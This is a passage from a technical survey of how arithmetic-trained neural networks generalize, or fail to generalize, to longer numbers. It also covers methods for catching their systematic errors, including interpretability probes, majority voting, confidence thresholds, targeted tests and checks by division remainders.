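digits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *d* = 37, that is 1,022 digits. Deeper models can represent the same calculation, yet six-layer models did slightly worse than shallower ones. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper models learn shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths.

Multiplication was harder. McLeish and colleagues' models were almost perfect on numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest in training, but did poorly on longer ones. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, a follow-up to *Position Coupling*, had more success with longer numbers by having the model write out intermediate steps. For 37 × 925, the model first writes 37 × 5, 37 × 2 and 37 × 9, then keeps a running total of the shifted results. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, the models multiplied 20-digit numbers by 15-digit numbers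 with a median accuracy of at least 78 percent.

The same approach works for adding many numbers. Models trained on up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each could add 30 numbers of 30 digits each, and the best design had a median accuracy of at least 90 percent. An answer of this size is correct only if all 1,023 of its tokens are right. If errors were independent, 90 percent accuracy would mean about one wrong token in 10,000.

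The running totals would also show where the first mistake in each wrong answer occurs, but the paper reports accuracy without reporting where these mistakes occur. The few remaining errors could be random or all occur at the same kind of step.

### Learning length from a related task

Cai and colleagues (2025) trained models on addition with up to 16 digits and on related tasks with up to 32, without changing the embeddings. One related task was to add each column without carrying, and another was to mark where carries occur. For 358 + 267, the column sums without carrying are 515, and adding the carries from the units and tens gives 625. The two tasks therefore cover the column sums and carries that a model needs for longer additions.

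Models trained on addition alone failed soon after 16 digits, but many of those trained on all three tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training on longer subtraction problems also helped. Training on copying the first operand didn't, so exposure to longer inputs isn't enough. When transfer succeeded, models tended to use the same attention heads across tasks.

Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where none of the tasks had training examples, so the related tasks had moved the point of failure to their own maximum length. Between 17 and 32 digits, accuracy fluctuated during training and varied with the model's starting weights. The paper doesn't analyse the wrong sums, so we don't know whether the models that failed to transfer ignored the digits beyond the 16th or made some other error.

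Transfer worked best when the tasks' maximum lengths were within a factor of two of each other. Pretraining on ordinary text and code also helped. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, on short sums, the versions with more pretraining generalized better to longer sums. It would be hard to predict where such a model will fail, because its pretraining data contain many tasks of many lengths.

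### Learning one step at a time

More recent work has produced much longer correct answers by training models on single steps of a known procedure. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that moves around a grid. At each step, the network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves by at most one cell. It learns by imitating the recorded steps of a correct program.

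For decimal addition, the network trained on 225 sums of at most three digits. It made no errors in tests of up to 2,450 digits, where the hardware ran out of memory. For multiplication, it trained on 10,000 examples of up to five digits and worked at up to 180 digits.

These networks are not transformers, and their training data provide far more guidance than question-answer pairs alone would. The researchers also matched the size of the network's memory to the number of internal states in the program it imitates.

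The evidence that the networks make no errors is also limited. A network passed a given length if it got two sets of tests right: ten random pairs, five of exactly that length and five of at most that length, and every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit. A network that failed on a quarter of random pairs would still get all ten right about 6 percent of the time. Papazov and colleagues point out that no general procedure can prove that a trained network and the program always agree.

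*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) takes a similar approach to binary multiplication. The input is a grid that already contains the product of every pair of binary digits. A network with 321 weights updates each cell from its immediate neighbours, which moves the products into the right columns and passes on carries. The program repeats the update until the grid stops changing.

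After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, the network got every test product right, including those of numbers with 4,096 binary digits. The test used only 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths, so it could have missed a failure rate of a few percent at any one length.

Length matters so little in this design because each step involves only small values like those in training, even though longer numbers need more steps. Under the correct rule, a cell receives at most one new product digit and one carry at a time, so it never holds a number larger than 3, however long the operands are. The program also rounds every cell to a whole number after each update, which stops small errors from accumulating.

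Wei tested five other designs on the same grid, including transformers. They were also perfect at single steps during training, but their accuracy fell to zero when they were applied repeatedly to larger grids. Wei blames the transformers' failure on attention, whose weights are spread over more cells in a larger grid. Wei doesn't describe the wrong products, so we can't tell whether the errors followed a rule.

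### Are long carry chains still a weak point?

The shift-invariance theorem predicts errors when a carry passes through more columns than the model can take into account. If the training numbers are long, random test sums almost never contain such a carry. For a model trained on 40 digits and tested on 100, we would expect about 3 in 10^38 sums to contain one. The errors that Zhou and colleagues found must therefore have had other causes.

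When errors with and without carries were compared, the two kinds were about equally common. If the errors were counted by digit, carries that made no difference would produce this result, because about half the columns in a long random sum receive a carry. But the comparison doesn't separate short carry chains from long ones.

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, nearly all the failed 20-digit sums had at least three carries, including two in a row. This is little evidence of a rule about carries, because more than 98 percent of random 20-digit sums meet the same conditions. Longer runs of carries had no further effect, which is better evidence and suggests that long chains weren't the main problem.

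Writing the answer in reverse may make long chains easy. Cho and colleagues examined a one-layer model and found that one attention head focuses on the two operand digits *a* and *b* to be added. Another focuses on the digits of the previous column, including the answer digit *c* that the model has just written. Those three digits are enough to tell whether that column produces a carry:

a + b − c = 9 or 10 if there is a carry, and 0 or −1 if there isn't

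A model that uses this rule never has to look more than one column back, so a carry through 50 columns is no harder than a carry through two. The rule doesn't work in the normal order, because the model hasn't yet written the lower digits. Zhou and colleagues found that their best type of model lost accuracy beyond 60 digits in that order, and they suspect carries were the reason.

A model can score high and still fail on every long carry chain. Only about 0.4 percent of random 100-digit sums contain a carry that passes through four or more columns whose two digits add up to 9, so a model that got all of these wrong could still score 99.6 percent. None of the scores for the label methods rules out such a failure.

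The tests by Papazov and colleagues include some carries that travel further than in training. A carry can pass through at most two columns of a three-digit sum, whereas a random 2,450-digit sum contains on average about one that passes through three or more. But their repeated-digit sums don't add harder cases, because every column in 777 + 777 produces its own carry and 555 + 444 has no carries. A better test would use sums like 999 + 1 and 9999 + 1, with carry chains ranging from one column to the full length of the number.

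## Can errors on unseen lengths be predicted or caught?

Researchers found most of the error rules described so far by running a model on unfamiliar inputs and studying its wrong answers. People who rely on a model would rather predict the rule from familiar data, or at least catch wrong answers as they appear. Some evidence from small models suggests that the rule can be predicted. The usual methods for catching wrong answers work much better on random errors than on systematic ones.

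### Forecasting the rule from familiar data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because it contained only strings on which they agree. One rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that no closing bracket comes before its partner. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `((()`, but only the first accepts `)(`, which has one bracket of each kind in the wrong order.

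The task raises the same problem as three-digit addition, where true addition and truncated addition also fit the training data equally well. But it involves no arithmetic, and the test strings were no longer than the longest training strings, so the study doesn't test length extrapolation.

All the models classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule does. Another 28 rejected at least 90 percent of the strings, including three that rejected them all. Li and colleagues describe the models as clustering around rules, but this description fits the one-layer models best. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, about 130 rejected between 10 and 90 percent of the strings, so many of them followed a rule only loosely.

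Eighteen one-layer models followed a third rule that the researchers hadn't planned for. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would be right only about 75 percent of the time on familiar strings, so the models must have used something better there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models learned to override it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. All 18 models had trained without weight decay, which might have removed it. The first bracket predicts nearly all of their answers on the test strings. About 55 percent of those strings began with a closing bracket, which explains why the models' accuracy was also about 55 percent, close to what guessing would give.

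Li and colleagues looked at each model's attention at the end of familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow. Some attention heads separated the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. Only 68 percent of the models that rejected more than half had such a head, so the forecast missed some of them.

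On models held out of the analysis, forecasts from the attention heads did worse than simpler forecasts from three training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay. The usual measure is the AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a random model that follows the nesting rule above a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The attention heads scored 0.85, while the training settings scored 0.95 without any information from inside the models. The attention heads were more useful for combinations of depth and weight decay that the other models didn't share, scoring 0.73 against 0.54 for the training settings.

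An attention pattern can also predict that a model will follow a rule without helping it do so. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, models with one type of bracket-tracking head followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Models with another type followed it more, so those heads had been making the models less likely to follow the rule. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, so a researcher who switches off a component and tests only familiar inputs may wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

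*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B are right after a change in wording or format. In one task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two bounds. A probe on the vector at the end of the prompt told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.955, but this fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed. The paper's causal method starts from an intermediate result that the model is known to use. It copies the part of the vector that carries this result from the new prompt into familiar prompts, then checks whether the answers change as they should. Its AUROC fell only from 0.907 to 0.856 with the same format change.

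The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one predicts the general behaviour of a whole model and the other predicts whether single answers are correct. But the method of Huang and colleagues assumes that a model is probably right when it treats a new input in the same way as familiar ones. This assumption fails for the small adder of Xu and colleagues, which gets 1349 + 2705 wrong because it treats the sum as 349 + 705. Researchers also couldn't use three-digit sums to find where the model stores the total of the thousands column, because that total is always 0 in those sums.

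### Drifting towards one answer

Earlier work on images and text suggested a much simpler forecast. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. As the test inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually drifted towards one constant answer, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that guess is a probability of 10 percent for each, so the network becomes less confident as the inputs become less familiar.

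Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are the same for every input. Unfamiliar inputs produce vectors that line up less well than familiar ones with the directions the weights respond to, so the products shrink from layer to layer and the biases increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the vector in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant answer.

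They used this to train models that abstain. A model earned 1 point for the right class, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining, and it learned to predict the points for each option. With ten classes, a blind guess earns on average

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5

points, so a model that drifts towards the constant answer drifts towards abstaining. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the images, this model abstained more and more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did.

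Kang and colleagues didn't find the drift in images altered to fool the network, or in photos of faces with speckled noise, for which the network predicted higher ages, perhaps because the noise looked like wrinkles. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that the drift depends on something that limits the output or the vectors inside the network, as the softmax function limits probabilities. They trained several small networks to square numbers between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the predictions of a network whose units have a limited output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The predictions of another network, whose units have no upper limit, kept growing, but it gave about 1,100 for the square of 200 when the correct answer was 40,000.

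The truncating adder has a softmax output, but it doesn't drift either. Its probabilities barely change on four-digit sums, whereas drift would move them towards the general frequencies of the digits. This is probably because the parts of the network that produce the answer have learned to ignore the thousands column. They would then process 1349 + 2705 almost the same way as 349 + 705, so the vectors wouldn't shrink.

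Kang and colleagues measured how unusual an input is by training a separate classifier to distinguish test data from training data. Such a classifier could separate four-digit from three-digit sums almost perfectly by checking for a nonzero thousands digit. The adder would still assign high confidence to its answers, and giving it an option to abstain would probably not help.

### Confidence and distance

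A common safeguard is to reject answers the model gives a low probability. This can't catch truncation errors, because any threshold that accepts 1054 for the short sum will also accept it for the long one.

Large models' confidence also becomes less reliable when the inputs change. Huang and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B could work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.935 on the usual sentences and 0.650 on rephrased ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that the relationship can reverse, with a high probability predicting correct answers when a model's reasoning mode was off and wrong answers when it was on.

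Another approach is to reject inputs that are too far from the training data. For sums, a program can easily count the digits and refuse any operand longer than those in training. That would have stopped every truncation error in the original experiment. It would also have blocked correct answers from models that do extrapolate, and it works only if someone knows the training lengths. Counting digits would miss the errors of the model whose training numbers all ended in 0, because 347 + 215 has no more digits than the sums it had seen.

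Distance from the training data can also mislead. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on values of sin(x² + y²) in part of a ring and tested them farther out. Because the function repeats itself, anyone who had recognised the formula could have worked out 56.3 percent of the distant values from the range already covered in training. These points were farther from the training data on average than the rest (1.16 against 0.82), so a detector based on distance would tend to rate them as less reliable.

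### Taking a vote

Many systems collect several answers and keep the most common one. Suppose that each of five answers is wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

The vote is therefore wrong at most about 16 percent of the time. The error rate is lower if the wrong answers differ, because two matching right answers can then outvote three different wrong ones. But if all five answers follow the same wrong rule, which fails on 30 percent of the sums, the vote is still wrong on 30 percent of them.

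The answers can also be repeated samples from a single model. Voting then removes errors that are rare on a given question and reinforces common ones. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a sum 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over five samples gives that answer 68 percent of the time.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found many such cases in 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7 percent for a small Llama model. Average accuracy doesn't show this harm, because large gains on a few problems raised it slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

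Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't seem to solve this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* compared weighted with plain voting in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and after statistical correction, weighted voting did better in none of them. The two kinds of vote chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. Weighting would make hardly any difference with the truncating adder, since almost every sample would be the same wrong answer.

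Separately trained models offer more protection if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors, but the weaker models must also have reduced it.

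Adding voters doesn't remove a shared error. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the vote's error rate approaches the probability of a case where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Every four-digit sum is such a case for padded adders trained on three digits.

When errors overlap only partly, voting helps up to a point. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for voters that are each right with probability p. If the correlation ρ measures how much of the cause of their errors they share, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

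Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the vote is still wrong 12 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single voter. The correlations measured between most pairs of open models from different families would leave between 21 and 90 percent of the single model's error.

Networks can agree on a wrong answer, although some users treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Rocha and colleagues found an example in curve fitting, using networks that had learned to predict 1/r² from nearby points. Beyond those points, the networks' disagreement with one another was only 9 percent as large as their error. Networks of this type all continue in straight lines outside the training data, so they made similar errors.

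Disagreement between models is more informative when the models are likely to fail in different ways. Collatz models that have learned the same pairs give the same wrong answers even when they use different number bases, whereas the long-addition models of Zhou and colleagues varied widely from seed to seed.

Comparing models trained on different lengths should also help catch errors. If two padded adders follow the truncation formula, the one trained on two digits outputs 54 for 1349 + 2705, and the one trained on three digits outputs 1054. A vote between them cannot produce the correct answer, 4054, but their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

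### Reading errors from inside the model

A model's internal vectors may contain signs of an error that its answer doesn't show. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it added three-digit numbers. They trained one probe to read the hundreds digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit. Each was about 90 percent accurate, even on a set where half of the model's answers were wrong. Comparing the two readings, or training a single probe to detect errors directly, told right answers from wrong ones with more than 90 percent accuracy.

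The probes could have been doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues tested this at an early layer, where probes could already read the digits of both operands but not the correct sum. The probes therefore seem to rely on a result that the model computes in later layers. That result may be incomplete, which would explain why the model sometimes fails to write it.

Detection would be harder in normal use, because Gemma got only about 1 percent of these sums wrong. If a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, only about one in six of the answers it flags will be wrong.

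The probes carried over fairly well to steps in word problems, with about 85 percent accuracy when the model wrote each step as an equation. Probes trained on a wider range of numbers reached 72 percent on steps written in ordinary prose. Finding an error didn't usually lead to a correction, though. One detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. When the researchers asked the model to redo them, it fixed at most 21 of the wrong steps (11.8 percent).

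None of this tests whether a probe works on longer numbers than it was trained on. Sun and colleagues included numbers of up to five digits but trained the probes on the same range. A probe trained on the truncating adder's three-digit sums would have almost no wrong answers to learn from. The adder's vectors may still contain some trace of the thousands digits, but finding it would require longer sums, and anyone who has those can see the errors directly.

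Asking a model to check its own work has a related weakness. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models short solutions to check. Most of the models usually noticed an error when two numbers didn't match, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples." When the solution gave the same wrong number both times, here 16, Qwen-2.5-1.5B caught the error in only about 12 percent of cases, and the other models also had great difficulty. Yet all four could add 5 and 8 correctly when they had to produce the result themselves.

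Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads in the middle layers that compare the two numbers in the solution. The models compute the correct sum only in later layers, after this comparison. When the researchers copied a vector from layer 22 of the Qwen model back into layer 1, its accuracy on errors where the two numbers matched rose by about 81 percentage points. The information was available, but the model didn't normally use it for checking. A systematic error is likely to pass this comparison if the model repeats it throughout a solution.

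### Tests where the rules disagree

The bracket experiment also shows how to test for a suspected rule. Li and colleagues wrote down the two rules that fit the training data, then tested the models only on strings where the rules give different answers. A single four-digit sum chosen this way would have exposed the truncating adder. The choice of task also matters, because a few sums modulo 101 would reveal the problem, which sums modulo 100 can't reveal however many are tested.

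Random tests work poorly when the informative inputs are rare. Only about 0.4 percent of random 100-digit sums contain long carry chains, so a test of 500 such sums includes two with long chains on average and has a 13 percent chance of including none. A researcher who suspects that carries cause errors can instead write 500 sums that all contain a long chain.

Such tests find only rules that someone has thought of. Li and colleagues discovered the first-bracket rule because they compared the models' answers to individual strings and saw an unexpected third group. They would have learned very little from the 55 percent accuracy alone.

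### Checking by exact computation

The safest check for arithmetic is a program that computes the exact answer. It has to take the numbers directly from the original question, because a language model can miscopy them when passing them to the program, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied the result a program returned.

Another possibility is to make the learned system a program. Rocha and colleagues point to an earlier system, ∂ILP, which trains by gradual adjustments, as a neural network does, but then extracts a set of logical rules and discards the network. The program it learned from the integers 0 to 6 worked on integers of any size.

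Unlike training a network, searching for an exact formula can also reveal a wrong answer before it is tested on new data. When Rocha and colleagues included sine among the allowed operations, their search recovered sin(x² + y²) and fitted the training data almost perfectly. Without sine, even the best formula left a clear error on the training data, so the researchers could tell that it was wrong. For three-digit addition, the training error wouldn't reveal the mistake, because truncated addition also fits every training sum. But a person could read the program and see that it stops at the third column.

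When computing the whole answer would take a lot of computation, a program can check a property that every correct answer must have. The result of a long Collatz step, for example, is always odd, and rejecting even answers would have caught 88 percent of the base-27 model's errors.

An old method for checking sums and products compares remainders after division by 9. The numbers 1349 and 2705 leave remainders of 8 and 5, which add up to 13, so the correct sum must leave 4. The answer 1054 leaves 1, so it must be wrong.

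How well this works depends on the rule behind the errors. Truncation makes the sum too small by 1000 × (A + B), where A and B are the dropped thousands digits. Since 1000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, the check misses the error only if A + B is a multiple of 9, which is true for 11 of the 99 possible pairs. The same check with 11 misses 8 different pairs, so using both catches every truncated four-digit sum. Checking remainders after division by 10, 100 or 1000 would catch none of these errors, because the last three digits are always right.
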